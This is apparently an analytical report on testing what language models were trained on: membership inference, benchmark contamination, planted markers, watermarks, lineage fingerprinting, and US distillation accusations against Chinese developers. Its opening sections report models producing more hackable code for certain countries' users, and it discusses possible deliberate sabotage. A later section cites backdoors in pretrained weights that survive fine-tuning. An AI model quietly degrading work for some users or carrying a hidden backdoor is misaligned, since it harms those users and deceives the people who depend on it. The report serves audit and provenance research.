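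A third company, Hirundo, has reported a similar effect in Qwen3-Coder. It says in *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries* (Luria, 2026) that apps for "a US defense contractor" were 19% more likely to be hackable than apps for "a Chinese defense contractor". Hirundo changed only the nationality, which makes its comparison much cleaner than Booz Allen's. The reported difference is far smaller than 130%, though the two firms measured different things. Hirundo also publishes a modified version of the model that it says fixes the problem. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) found no independent replication by 1 November.

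Hirundo altered the weights to remove what it calls the model's alignment with the Communist Party, and the gap disappeared. This does not show that political training caused the gap, because a change can remove a behaviour without reversing what caused it. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and almost completely realigned it by training it on correct health advice, though a lack of health advice had not caused the misalignment.

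### Weighing one history against another

The premise that nothing else favours one history is usually false. Some histories are more plausible than others before any test, and a result can favour one over another, as the likelihood ratio measures. Bayes' rule combines the two:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are how much more probable one explanation seems than another before the test, and the posterior odds are the same comparison afterwards.

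Suppose an open-weight model from another company says that it is ChatGPT. Many people would conclude that the developer trained it on ChatGPT's outputs. But there are other explanations:

- Someone may have put the name in the system prompt. Qwen2.5's default prompt, for example, tells the model that it is Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud, and a host can replace that line with another.
- The pretraining text may include conversations with ChatGPT that people posted online.
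- The developer may have used outputs from a third model that had already picked up the habit.

Someone who downloads a model can check the system prompt, but the other explanations are harder to exclude. To use invented numbers, if only 60% of models trained directly on ChatGPT's outputs would make this claim, because some developers remove the name from the data, and 20% of other models would too, the likelihood ratio is 3. Someone who thought there was a 20% chance of such training (odds of 1 to 4) should then move to odds of 3 to 4, or about 43%. The House Homeland Security Committee, whose joint report says that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models, would start with higher odds. Someone who started with even odds should move to 75%.

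Asking the model 1,000 times would not help much, because it would probably repeat the claim whichever explanation is true. A different kind of evidence would help more.

Suppose a model, given the opening of an obscure diary, continues it word for word for 50 tokens. If a model that had never seen the diary had a 30% chance of getting each token right, it would get all 50 with a probability of about 1 in 10²⁶. If a model trained on the diary had a 10% chance of reciting the passage, the likelihood ratio would be around 10²⁵. No reasonable prior odds could outweigh that. The evidence is this strong only when the text is hard to predict. For a standard legal clause where each token is 90% predictable, the same calculation gives a ratio of only about 20.

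How much an output reveals about a model's training depends on which two possible training histories a tester compares. The recited passage is overwhelming evidence that the model was trained on the diary's text. But the model would recite it equally well whether the developer got the text from the publisher or from a pirate site, so the passage provides almost no evidence about which source the developer used.

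The case of DeepSeek's insecure code is much closer to the ChatGPT example. Tom's Hardware lists several explanations that the Washington Post considered, including deliberate sabotage, a learned association between certain groups and rebellion, and a lack of good training material from places such as Tibet. The results only slightly favour some of these over others. A saboteur would probably want more than one extra flawed program in twelve, though a cautious one might settle for that. The worst code went to the Islamic State, which has many enemies besides Beijing, and this fits a general association with bad things better than a plan to harm China's opponents. A lack of local material is a poor explanation for the results for Taiwan, which has a large technology industry. Because this evidence is weak, people's conclusions about sabotage mostly reflect what they believed beforehand, which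 may be why LaHood and Heim reached such different views.

A better-designed output test could separate some of these explanations. Apart from the United States, every place or group on CrowdStrike's list was politically charged. The company could have added a remote but uncontroversial place, such as Greenland. Prompts mentioning it should also produce worse code if the cause is a lack of local training material, but not if the cause is a learned political association.

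## Testing whether a text was in the training data

A model that recites 50 tokens of an obscure diary almost certainly had the diary in its training data. Models cannot recite most of their training text, but it leaves fainter traces. Membership inference is the attempt to determine from those traces whether a particular text was in the training data. Authors and publishers want such a test for copyright claims, and people who run benchmarks want it to detect contamination.

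### Surprise as a clue

Training raises the probability that a model gives to each token in its training text. The model should therefore find that text less surprising than similar text from elsewhere. The usual measure is the average log-probability per token:

score(x) = (1/L) × Σ log p(token i | earlier tokens)

Here L is the number of tokens in the text x. The tester chooses a threshold and flags any text that scores above it as a *member*, meaning a text from the training data. Someone with the weights can compute the score in a single pass.

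Someone who can see only a model's outputs has to estimate the probability it gives each word. Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation*, give a model the opening of a text, sample the next word several times, and record how often the samples match the real word or come close to it in meaning. They repeat this for every word and measure how the estimates shift when other texts are placed before the opening. On GPT-5-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, their test identified an average of 42% of the texts that were in the training data, while wrongly flagging 5% of other texts.

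### Predictable texts and newer texts

A text can be predictable to a model without having been in its training data. Suppose a shop's terms and conditions resemble those on thousands of other websites, so a model gives each token a probability of 0.8, for a score of −0.22. A novel that was in the training data might average 0.2 per token, for a score of −1.61. Any threshold low enough to flag the novel also flags the terms and conditions, whether or not the developer trained on them.

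Researchers have tried to correct for this. One method compares the score with how far an ordinary compression program can shrink the text. Another, called Min-K%, uses only the least probable tokens. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) tested these methods on pairs of documents matched for source, length and difficulty, with only one document in each pair coming from the training data. The compression method ranked a random training document above a random document from outside the training data 51.7% of the time, and Min-K% did so 52.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

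Dates cause another false signal. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, describe a popular evaluation of membership tests that compares Wikipedia articles from before 2017 with articles from after 2023. A model may predict the text of an article about a 2023 referendum poorly because the event is new, even if it would predict any 2016 article it was not trained on well. On several benchmarks built like this, simple programs that did not use the model told the two groups apart better than the best published membership tests. Niu and colleagues measured their 42% on an updated version of one such benchmark, so some of it may come from the dates.

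### Why the false positive rate is hard to know

An author who accuses a developer of training on a book has to show that the test would rarely flag the book if the developer had not used it. Zhang and colleagues argue that nobody can show this for a large commercial model. The false positive rate for a book is how often the test would still flag it in models trained the same way on everything except that book. To measure that rate, the author would have to train such models, but the author doesn't have the rest of the training data, and training even a few large models would cost too much.

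Testing other books that the developer certainly did not use does not establish the false positive rate for the book in question. Zhang and colleagues imagine an unused text that becomes easy for the model to predict in half of all training runs, by chance, while every other unused text stays hard. Tests on the other texts would give an estimated false positive rate of zero, but the true rate for this text would be 50%.

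One team tried to make the comparison fairer by using scientific papers from the month before a model's training cutoff and the month after, which removes most of the difference in dates. But the developer may have collected its papers a year before the cutoff, in which case neither group would be in the training data. The comparison also can't show whether older papers were in the training data.

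Another proposed test compares a published text with its unpublished drafts. Zhang and colleagues object with a thought experiment in which J. K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random from a list and could equally have called him Leo Osborne. A model trained without the novels would still assign a higher probability to the Harry Potter version, because its training data would include reviews, fan pages and Wikipedia articles about Harry Potter. For the same reason, a model's ability to summarise a book does not show that the book was in its training data, though some authors have offered this ability as evidence against OpenAI.

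### An experiment with the missing comparison model

Comparison models do exist for some fully open models. The Allen Institute had released the data and training order for OLMo 2 1B, so Banaei and colleagues could repeat the last 50 billion tokens of its pretraining with a few changes. They prepared 7,814 pairs of similar documents and inserted one document from each pair, chosen at random, into the training data. The institute's own version, which had not been trained on the inserted documents, served as the comparison model.

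The main results cover 4,832 pairs of documents that were new to the model, with one document from each pair inserted once into the training data. On average, insertion made each token about 2.2% more probable, and the inserted document gained more probability than its partner in 85% of pairs. However, the effect varied too much between documents to identify many of them. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of documents that were not in the training data, the basic test found 3.8% of the inserted documents. Allowing for the noise in each document's score raised this to 8.8%, and also setting a separate threshold for each source raised it to 31.4%. Short posts from question-and-answer sites were much easier to detect than scientific papers.

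The basic test worked much better on repeated texts. It found 6% of scientific papers that appeared once in the training data, 41% of those that appeared four times and 79% of those that appeared eight times. These figures are rough because there were only about 100 pairs at each of the higher levels of repetition.

Tokens in papers that the team had left out also became about 4.3% more probable, apparently because the team had inserted many other papers from the same site. Inserting a paper added only about 2.3%. If a new model assigns a publisher's articles a higher probability than an old one did, the cause may be other publishers' articles.

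The evidence is much stronger for whole collections, because the variation between documents averages out. With the exact comparison model, a test at the 5% significance level needed 13 matched pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting that the inserted documents were in the training data. The test needed 14 pairs when the comparison was a second official OLMo run, which used the same data in a different order, and 87 when it was only the checkpoint from before the final training stage.

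This partly answers Zhang and colleagues. A publisher with many articles can get good evidence if it also has similar articles that the developer could not have used and a comparison model trained on nearly the same data, but few publishers have both. A downloader might come closest to meeting these conditions when a developer releases both the base model and the fine-tuned version, because the base model can serve as the comparison when testing for texts in the fine-tuning data.

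### Searching a million texts

Even when a test's false positive rate is known, most of the texts it flags can be false positives if few of the candidates were in the training data. Suppose a developer used 1% of a million candidate texts, and a test flags 20% of these and 1% of the rest. The test would flag 2,000 texts correctly and 9,900 wrongly.

| | Used in training | Not used |
|---|---|---|
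| Candidate texts | 10,000 | 990,000 |
| Flagged | 2,000 | 9,900 |

Only 17% of the 11,900 flagged texts were in the training data. A flag is still useful evidence, because it raises the probability that a text was included from 1% to 17%. If an author already had good reason to put that probability at 50%, the same flag would raise it to 95%.

False alarms matter more than missed members when few of the tested texts were in the training data. Niu and colleagues' test finds 42% of members but wrongly flags 5% of other texts. If 10,000 of a million texts were in the training data, a test with those rates would correctly flag 4,200 texts and wrongly flag 49,500, so only 8% of its flags would be right. For 90% of flags to be right in the same sample, a test that finds 20% of members would need a false positive rate of about 0.02%. By the 3/n rule, confirming a rate that low would require testing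 more than 13,000 known non-members without a false alarm.

Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control*, add a procedure to existing tests that keeps the expected share of flags that are wrong below a chosen limit. *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (2025) also aims to control the risk of false identification, and points out that a good average error rate does not guarantee that any single flag is correct.

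Such procedures can make a list of accusations more reliable, but they cannot add evidence. When Banaei and colleagues applied one with a limit of 5%, their basic test flagged no documents, even when half the candidates were in the training data. The guarantee also depends on having non-members that resemble the candidates, which is the difficulty Zhang and colleagues raised.

People can also deliberately interfere with a membership test. *What Really is a Member?* (2025) describes how a disgruntled author could plant text on the web that makes the test flag a document the developer never used. The author could then bring a baseless copyright claim against the developer.

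### Markers planted before training

An owner who acts before publishing can know the false positive rate exactly. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a newspaper could hide a random string in the code of a web page, where readers will not see it. The test works as follows:

1. Generate 1,000 random strings of the same form and choose one at random.
2. Publish the page with the chosen string and keep the other 999 secret.
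3. When a model comes out, calculate its score for all 1,000 strings and rank them.

If the page had no influence on the training data, the model is independent of the newspaper's random choice, so the chosen string is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking. Its chance of coming first is 1 in 1,000, so p = 0.001. More generally, its chance of ranking among the top k of N strings is at most k/N. This holds however the developer trained the model, so the test needs no comparison model. The test also avoids the Harry Potter problem, because nobody writes reviews or fan pages about a random string.

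The method's main limitation is that the owner must plan ahead, so it can't help an author whose book came out ten years ago. A developer's software may also strip hidden text from web pages, and a string that appears only once may affect the model too little to rank first. Ranking the strings requires token probabilities, which are available to anyone who downloads the model but not to many users of hosted models.

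If 10,000 newspapers ran this test on a model trained on none of their pages, about ten would find their string ranked first by chance. Other sites may also copy a page along with its hidden string, so a high rank can show that some marked copy was in the training data, but not that the developer took it from the newspaper.

### Watermarked datasets

A watermark spreads the marker through the wording of a whole dataset. *Leave No Trace* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method, called TRACE. The owner has a language model rewrite the dataset, and a secret key slightly influences which word the model picks when several would fit. A model fine-tuned on the rewritten text picks up some of these word preferences.

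To test a suspect model, the owner asks it questions from the dataset and uses the key to score the words in its answers, which requires no access to the model beyond its outputs. If the model was not trained on the watermarked data, the average score should be one half. TRACE counts only the words at points where another model's next-word prediction was uncertain, because the watermark has the most influence there.

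TRACE fine-tuned three open-weight models on each of four watermarked question-and-answer datasets. The p-values for detecting the watermark ranged from 0.05 down to 2 × 10⁻¹⁷². In one case, the watermark was still easy to detect after further training on 2.9 million ordinary examples.

The smallest p-values should not be taken literally. The team also tested 12 combinations of model and dataset without watermarked fine-tuning. Reassuringly, none gave a p-value below 0.10, but five gave 1.00 after rounding. If the formula were right, p-values from such models would be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and only about one in 200 would round to 1.00. The formula must therefore rest on a wrong assumption about the scores. An owner could avoid the formula by scoring the same answers with 999 unused keys and ranking the real key among them, as long as the questions contain no watermarked text.

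TRACE also requires the owner to publish a rewritten version, which may suit a set of medical questions but not a novel. Most of the experiments involved fine-tuning, where the watermarked text was a large part of the new training data. Zhang, Das and colleagues cite work that detected a watermark when it covered as little as 5% of the training text. In a pretraining collection of 15 trillion tokens, 5% would be 750 billion, more than almost any single owner has.

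### Text the model can recite

Long verbatim extraction doesn't require the text's owner to prepare anything in advance. The tester gives the model a short opening from the text and checks whether it continues with the real text. Zhang and colleagues estimate the false positive rate as roughly the number of prompts tried divided by the number of plausible continuations. A passage of several original sentences has so many plausible continuations that a chance match is practically impossible. The estimate does not hold for predictable text, such as a list of numbers, or when the prompt already contains the answer.

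Cooper, Lemley and colleagues applied this idea to 200 books and 14 models in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025). They moved through each book ten characters at a time. At each step they gave the model 50 tokens from the book and calculated the probability that it would produce exactly the next 50. They counted a passage as extracted if this probability was at least 0.1%, which requires an average probability of about 87% per token.

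Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, but Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised almost all of George Orwell's *1984* and the first Harry Potter book. Given only the first few words of the Harry Potter book, it reproduced the whole book almost exactly. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026), a follow-up paper, cites this result as a notable example of memorisation.

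As with the diary, this shows that the book's words were in the training data, but not which copy they came from. Cooper and colleagues took the books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books. They report that Llama 3.1 70B was trained on Books3, but the recitation alone could not have established that. The training data may also have contained many copies of a popular book. Ma, Domingo and colleagues (2025) found in *Memorization* that extraction rates for Llama 3 models rose with a book's popularity, and therefore probably with the number of copies in the training data.

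Failing to extract a text from a model is weak evidence that the text was not in its training data. All the books in the study were in Books3, yet models whose developers had used that collection could not reproduce most of them. The author of a little-known novel is therefore unlikely to get proof by extraction, even if the developer used the book.

### Looking for contaminated benchmarks

Testers want to know whether a benchmark was in the training data before they trust a model's score on it. A benchmark should be easier to test than a single document because it is a collection of questions, but often only some of those questions were in the training data.

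Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, estimate how many questions a test needs in order to have an 80% chance of detecting contamination at the 5% significance level:

m ≈ (2.49 / (α × e))²

Here α is the share of questions that were in the training data, and e is the gap between the model's average scores on those questions and on the rest, measured in standard deviations. If α is 10% and e is 0.5, the test needs about 2,500 questions. With the same e and only 500 questions, about the size of SWE-bench Verified, the test would usually miss contamination unless at least 22% of the questions were in the training data. A report of "no evidence of contamination" may therefore mean only that the benchmark was too small. Shihab and colleagues found the formula unreliable for small tests and recommend simulating the planned test instead.

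They also recommend checking whether a program that reads only the texts can tell the seen group from the unseen one. If it can, a membership test may be detecting the same differences between the groups. In one of their experiments, all six comparisons failed this check because the two groups came from different collections.

*The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) evaluates three contamination tests on 25 models. The tests were right in 201 of 335 cases (60%). The results for OLMo 2 are especially useful because its training data is public. Many benchmarks separate practice questions, which developers may train on, from test questions, which they should not train on. OLMo 2's training data included the practice questions from GSM8K, a maths benchmark, but nothing from the other two benchmarks examined, MMLU and DROP.

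One method, called dataset inference, compares a benchmark's practice questions with its test questions. It correctly flagged GSM8K's practice questions as training data in all three sizes of OLMo 2. It also wrongly flagged those of MMLU and DROP in all three, possibly because the practice and test questions differ in style or difficulty. Across 18 cases, the three methods were right 12, 13 and 9 times. Answering "not in the training data" every time would have given 15 right answers.

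Another method, CoDeC, checks whether showing the model another question from the same benchmark makes it more confident. It usually does if the benchmark is unfamiliar, but not if the model has already learned it. CoDeC gave similar scores to practice and test questions, so it could not show whether a developer had trained on the practice questions, which is normal, or on the test questions.

Zarzecki and colleagues also tested models whose training data is secret. Dataset inference flagged the Qwen 3 and Llama 3.2 models for GSM8K's practice questions but did not flag Google's Gemma 3 models, so the researchers concluded that Gemma 3 had probably not been trained on those questions. This conclusion is plausible because the method had flagged OLMo 2 on the same benchmark. But the method also missed the practice questions of one medical benchmark in every medical model it was tried on, so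 the lack of a flag is only modest evidence. Zarzecki and colleagues say that these tests cannot replace a record of where the training data came from.

*Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, 2026) presented a version of the CoDeC idea that needs only outputs. The method shows the model similar documents from the same dataset and records whether they change its next-word prediction from right to wrong or from wrong to right. On 11 open models with known training data, it ranked a dataset from the training data above an unseen one 95% of the time. The unseen datasets were all newer than the training data, so differences in date may have helped the method tell them apart.

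The method did much worse on leading models. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually replied as assistants instead of continuing the text, which made their results unusable. For Kimi K2.6 and two DeepSeek models, datasets probably in the training data scored about the same as material from 2026. Lau and colleagues think one reason is that strong models already predict familiar text so well that extra examples rarely change their answers. They concede that outputs alone cannot prove a developer used specific data.

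### Recognising the subject of the training data

Outputs can sometimes reveal what kind of text a developer used to train a model. In *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes*, Rane (2026) fine-tuned a small Qwen model 36 times, using 18 datasets from five domains: medicine, code, mathematics, non-English text and stories. Each version answered 200 neutral prompts, such as "Describe your morning routine". A classifier then predicted the domain from the answers alone, and its training data excluded answers from any model fine-tuned on the same dataset.

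The classifier was right for 23 of the 36 models, an accuracy of 0.639, where guessing would score 0.20. The 95% interval is wide, from about 0.42 to 0.86, because there were only 18 datasets. The classifier confused code with mathematics even though the domains were very different from one another. Closely related domains, such as cardiology and oncology, would probably be much harder to distinguish. Rane used only one small base model, so the method may work less well on others.

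Knowing the domain of the training data is much less informative than knowing the documents, because many collections of documents fit the same domain. In a further test, Rane fine-tuned new models on different samples from the same datasets. A classifier developed using other models trained on those datasets identified the correct dataset 98% of the time. The models' answers reflected the dataset's general character and hardly depended on which examples were used in training.

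Suppose a hospital suspects that a company fine-tuned a model on stolen patient letters. A classifier result of "medicine" would not help much, because fine-tuning on public medical exam questions could produce the same result. Even a classifier that could recognise the hospital's letters as a collection could not show whether the company had used a particular patient's letter.

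## Testing which earlier models a model was built from

The company in the hospital example probably downloaded a model and fine-tuned it, rather than training one from random weights. An investigator has a much better chance of identifying the downloaded model than of identifying the letters.

A model can be built from another by starting with its weights, as Composer 2 was from Moonshot's base model. In distillation, the new model learns from the other model's outputs instead. It copies no weights, and the two models may differ in size, architecture and tokenizer. Two models can also write alike when neither was built from the other, because their developers collected the same web pages or aimed at the same benchmarks. Similar writing is therefore not enough to establish either relation, though people often infer one from it.

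### Why lineage is easier to test than training data

A tester who suspects that a model was built from Qwen can download Qwen and compare the two. There are only a few plausible base models of any size, and most are public, but nobody has a similar list of the texts a developer might have trained the model on.

Comparing weights can also show very clearly whether one model was built from another. If two models were trained separately from different random starting points, the correlation between a matrix of 16 million weights in one and the matching matrix in the other will typically be around 1/√16,000,000, or 0.00025. Ordinary fine-tuning changes weights so little that the correlation with the original stays close to 1. A developer who wanted to hide a model's origin could reorder the network's neurons, which moves the weights to different positions without changing the outputs. Testers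 therefore also need measures that don't depend on position.

Distillation leaves no such trace, because the new model does not copy the earlier model's weights. A tester has to look for signs of distillation in the new model's behaviour, which provides much weaker evidence.

Knowing a model's lineage for certain tells a buyer little about its training data. If a model descends from Qwen, the text Alibaba trained Qwen on also shaped that model, but Alibaba has not published that text. Comparing the two models doesn't show what data the second developer added either. If the ancestor is fully open, however, as OLMo is, the buyer can read the inherited part of the training data.

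### NVIDIA models built on Qwen weights

NVIDIA, the American chip company, publishes language models under the name Nemotron. It built some of them on Alibaba's Qwen weights, some on Meta's Llama weights and some on weights it had trained itself, and it documents which weights each model started from. *Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026) used this record to check two ways of detecting lineage. The researchers work for Cisco and VAIL, a company that fingerprints AI models. Both companies offer tools for tracing lineage, so they benefit if such tools look useful.

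Cisco's fingerprint comes from the model's files. It is a weighted average of five measures calculated from the weights.

VAIL runs each model on the same tokens and records its logits, the raw scores that software converts into token probabilities. It uses the logits to build a simple linear approximation of how the model turns inputs into outputs. The sizes of the approximation's eigenvalues, which describe how strongly it stretches its input in different directions, form what VAIL calls a behavioural fingerprint. Calculating this fingerprint requires more than output access, so someone who sees only a chatbot's answers could not do it.

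The researchers then listed each Nemotron model's nearest neighbours, meaning the models with the most similar fingerprints. They took the nearest 100 from VAIL's catalogue of 1,159 models and the nearest 15 from Cisco's catalogue of 184. Their measure, called enrichment, is

enrichment = Qwen's share of the nearest neighbours / Qwen's share of the whole catalogue

A value of 1 means Qwen models are as common among the neighbours as in the whole catalogue. The table shows Qwen's average share of the neighbours.

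| Origin of the Nemotron model's weights | By behaviour (VAIL) | By weights (Cisco) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 28.1% | 20.9% |
| NVIDIA | 20.4% | 11.9% |
| Llama | 3.9% | 0.0% |
| *Qwen's share of the catalogue* | 14.9% | 12.0% |

For the models built on Qwen, enrichment was 1.89 by behaviour and 1.74 by weights, and both 95% intervals were well above 1. The models built on Llama had few or no Qwen neighbours, much like Meta's own models, whose shares were 2.2% and 3.6%. NVIDIA's further training did not erase the difference between the groups.

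The order of the three groups is very unlikely to be due to chance. Chang and colleagues randomly reassigned the models to the groups 100,000 times, and their p-values imply that, with either method, at most one reassignment matched the real pattern. This test somewhat overstates the evidence, because many of the models are different sizes or versions of the same release.

But these averages would not help much in telling what a single model was built from. Measured by behaviour, Qwen's share ranged from 0% to 54% for models built on Qwen and from 1% to 38% for those built on NVIDIA's own weights. Measured by weights, it ranged from 7% to 33% (one to five of 15 neighbours) in both groups.

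That result is surprisingly weak for a method that can read the weights, probably partly because of how the researchers counted neighbours. A Nemotron model built on Qwen should closely resemble other Nemotron models built on the same Qwen weights, but those count as NVIDIA models. Cisco's catalogue contained 22 Nemotron models built on Qwen and about as many Qwen models, so the Nemotron models could easily displace Qwen models among the nearest neighbours. A buyer with one suspect model should compare it directly with the suspected parent.

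The two methods give different results for the models that NVIDIA built on its own weights. Qwen models made up 20.4% of their neighbours by behaviour, compared with an expected 14.9%, but almost exactly the expected share by weights. Training on text generated by Qwen models could explain this, because it could make NVIDIA's models behave like Qwen without giving them any of its weights. NVIDIA documents using Qwen models to generate training data.

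Chang and colleagues say they cannot distinguish this explanation from more mundane ones. The catalogues contain different models, the fingerprints measure different things, and the groups were small, with ten models in one catalogue and nine in the other. Since the ten ranged from 1% to 38%, the standard error of their average is probably around four points, so a gap of 5.5 points could be due to chance. A better test would compare the ten models by how much Qwen text NVIDIA used to train them. If the text caused the resemblance, the models trained on the most of it should be closest to Qwen.

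Of the 46 Nemotron models in VAIL's catalogue, 27 came from an American company but started from a Chinese company's weights. A buyer who avoids Chinese publishers could therefore still get a model built on Qwen's weights, along with any backdoor that survived NVIDIA's training. Chang and colleagues cite experiments in which backdoors planted in pretrained weights survived later fine-tuning. They suggest that developers could use a "model bill of materials" to list the earlier models a model was built from.

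### Unrelated models that look alike

Researchers have proposed simpler tests that compare only what two models write. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried one that counts how often two models produce the same tokens after the same prompts. They applied it to the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, whose developers had separately trained a very similar model on the same text with duplicates removed.

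The similarity score between the twins was 0.80. One of Pythia's real fine-tuned copies scored 0.77, while ten models from other families scored between 0.49 and 0.65. Any threshold low enough to flag the copy would also flag the twin, which had inherited nothing. The test would have put the chance of two independent models being as similar as the twins at about 1 in 100,000.

Similar training data was enough to produce this false match. Developers of large models rely heavily on data from the same public web, so a resemblance between two models is poor evidence that either copied the other.

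### Using the order of the training data

Kuditipudi and colleagues offer a much stronger test, which relies on the fact that models remember recent training data better than older data. They compare a model to a palimpsest, a parchment on which new writing covers the old without quite removing it. A developer who suspects that another model descends from its own can proceed as follows:

1. Take a random sample of its own training texts, with a record of when training reached each one.
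2. Calculate the log-probability that the suspect model gives to each text.
3. Subtract the log-probability from an unrelated model, to allow for some texts being easier to predict than others.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between the results and the order of training.

Developers normally shuffle their training data at random. Even a rival that trained on exactly the same texts would have used them in a different order, so the correlation for an unrelated model should be zero apart from chance. The newspaper's random string works the same way, but here the developer doesn't need to plan ahead because the shuffle has already supplied the randomness.

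The correlations are tiny, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs a lot of text. With n texts, the standard error of a correlation is about 1/√n. A correlation of 0.01 is one standard error with 10,000 texts, which could easily be chance, but ten standard errors with a million texts, which chance would almost never produce. The unrelated model in step 3 also helps a lot. In one test on a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, the p-value was 0.21 without it and about 10⁻¹⁹ with it.

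The researchers tested 29 models that other people had fine-tuned from Pythia, and the p-value was 10⁻⁸ or lower for 25 of them. The four exceptions were all of the smallest size tested. Three of those escaped detection but had become much worse at predicting ordinary text. Llama 3 and several OLMo models, which have no connection with Pythia, had p-values above 0.1, as expected.

The test also exposed a labelling mistake. Researchers often use a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters that is labelled as trained on data without duplicates. Its probabilities showed no correlation with the order of that dataset, but they correlated with the order of the version with duplicates, with a p-value of about 10⁻⁶⁰. This lineage test could identify the model's training data only because Pythia's developers had published both datasets and the order in which they used them.

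For most models, only the developer has those records. Moonshot could use this test to check whether a product contains one of its models, but the product's customers could not. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a developer could disclose part of the order, such as the sequence of Wikipedia articles, so outsiders could verify a result without seeing the rest of the data.

A developer that has the records needs little access to the suspect model. If a service returns only text, the developer can give it the opening of each training text and check whether the next token matches the original. With three million openings and one attempt at each, this test gave a p-value of 0.00016 for an OLMo model. The researchers estimated that testing a model through a hosted service would cost about $180 at OpenAI's May 2025 prices for a small model. Outputs can therefore be strong evidence of inherited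 weights, provided someone compares them with the right records.

These results are for fine-tuned copies. Distillation trains another model on the original's outputs without copying its weights, so any trace of the original data order would presumably be much weaker.

### Screening a hosted model

Most outside auditors have no secret records and cannot download the model inside a commercial product. *What Can Passive API Access Verify About Model Provenance?* (Kim and Lee, ICML 2026) examines what such an auditor can learn through a standard API, the interface software uses to send requests to a hosted model. The paper assumes the auditor does not control the prompts and has not planted a marker in the original model.

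The evaluation covered 182 variants from six model families and used a score based on the probability a model assigns to whole sequences of text. AUROC was between 0.85 and 1.00, so the score ranked a random descendant of the known model above a random non-descendant at least 85% of the time. The comparison models came from the same families as the descendants, which makes the result more impressive, because telling one Qwen model from another is harder than telling Qwen from Llama.

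The score cannot show which descendant a service is running or how the models in a family were built from one another. An auditor might learn that a coding product contains some version of a Kimi model, but not whether it is the original or a fine-tuned copy with weaker safeguards. A system prompt written for the purpose can also defeat the test.

The method requires the service to return the log-probability of each token it produces. If the service doesn't, methods that compare text can still work, provided the auditor knows the prompts. Kim and Lee conclude that the evidence is good enough for "triage" but not for enforcement.

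### The accusations of distillation

On 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American models. According to their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the six companies had extracted billions of tokens over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. The advisory lists the models that each company allegedly used. Moonshot, for example, is accused of training Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

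Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* notes that Anthropic had already made similar claims in February and that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had accused Moonshot in July. Researchers who spoke to the South China Morning Post at the time objected that there was no evidence for the claim about Kimi K3 (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

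The September advisory describes evidence that AI providers can collect from their own records. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists the main signs: groups of accounts with similar registration and payment details, resellers that hide where requests come from, and up to millions of queries on a single topic. MiniMax reportedly redirected its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. The signs in SecureWorld's summary do not include any comparison between the outputs of the Chinese and American models.

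The advisory's claim that the Chinese government was probably aware of all this is less well supported. SecureWorld points out that the agencies present it as an inference and give no direct evidence that the government directed the activity.

Some details in the agencies' claims are reasons for caution. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the list includes GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September. DeepSeek released later versions of V3, so the agencies may be wrong about the dates but right about the distillation. Their list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away.

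The Chinese government rejected the accusations the next day. Chan (2026), in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, quotes the foreign ministry's demand that the United States "refrain from making unfounded accusations or smears". The commerce ministry called the claims groundless and defended distillation as a neutral technique that developers worldwide use, including American ones. Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, report that the commerce ministry threatened to retaliate if Washington acted against Chinese companies. As reported, neither ministry's reply addresses the account records.

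The commerce ministry is right that the technique is common. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* makes the same point, and NVIDIA's use of text from Qwen is an example. The agencies also accept this, but they complain that the six companies broke the providers' terms of use and evaded access restrictions.

Comparing outputs could not have shown that. Suppose a tester found that Kimi K3 writes remarkably like Claude. Moonshot might have queried Claude through disguised accounts, but, as with a model whose outputs identify it as ChatGPT, the cause could also be text that other people had posted online or outputs from a third model. Moonshot could also have bought other people's conversations with Claude, a practice that *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) describes as harder to stop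 than direct querying. All these routes could produce the same resemblance, and only some involve breaking Anthropic's rules.

Test scores are no better as evidence of which earlier models a model was built from. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation could explain why Kimi K3 does well on general benchmarks but poorly at writing exploits. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so a dataset of Claude's answers would contain few examples of advanced hacking. This is plausible, but a company that had never used Claude and had put little effort into hacking would get the same pattern of scores.

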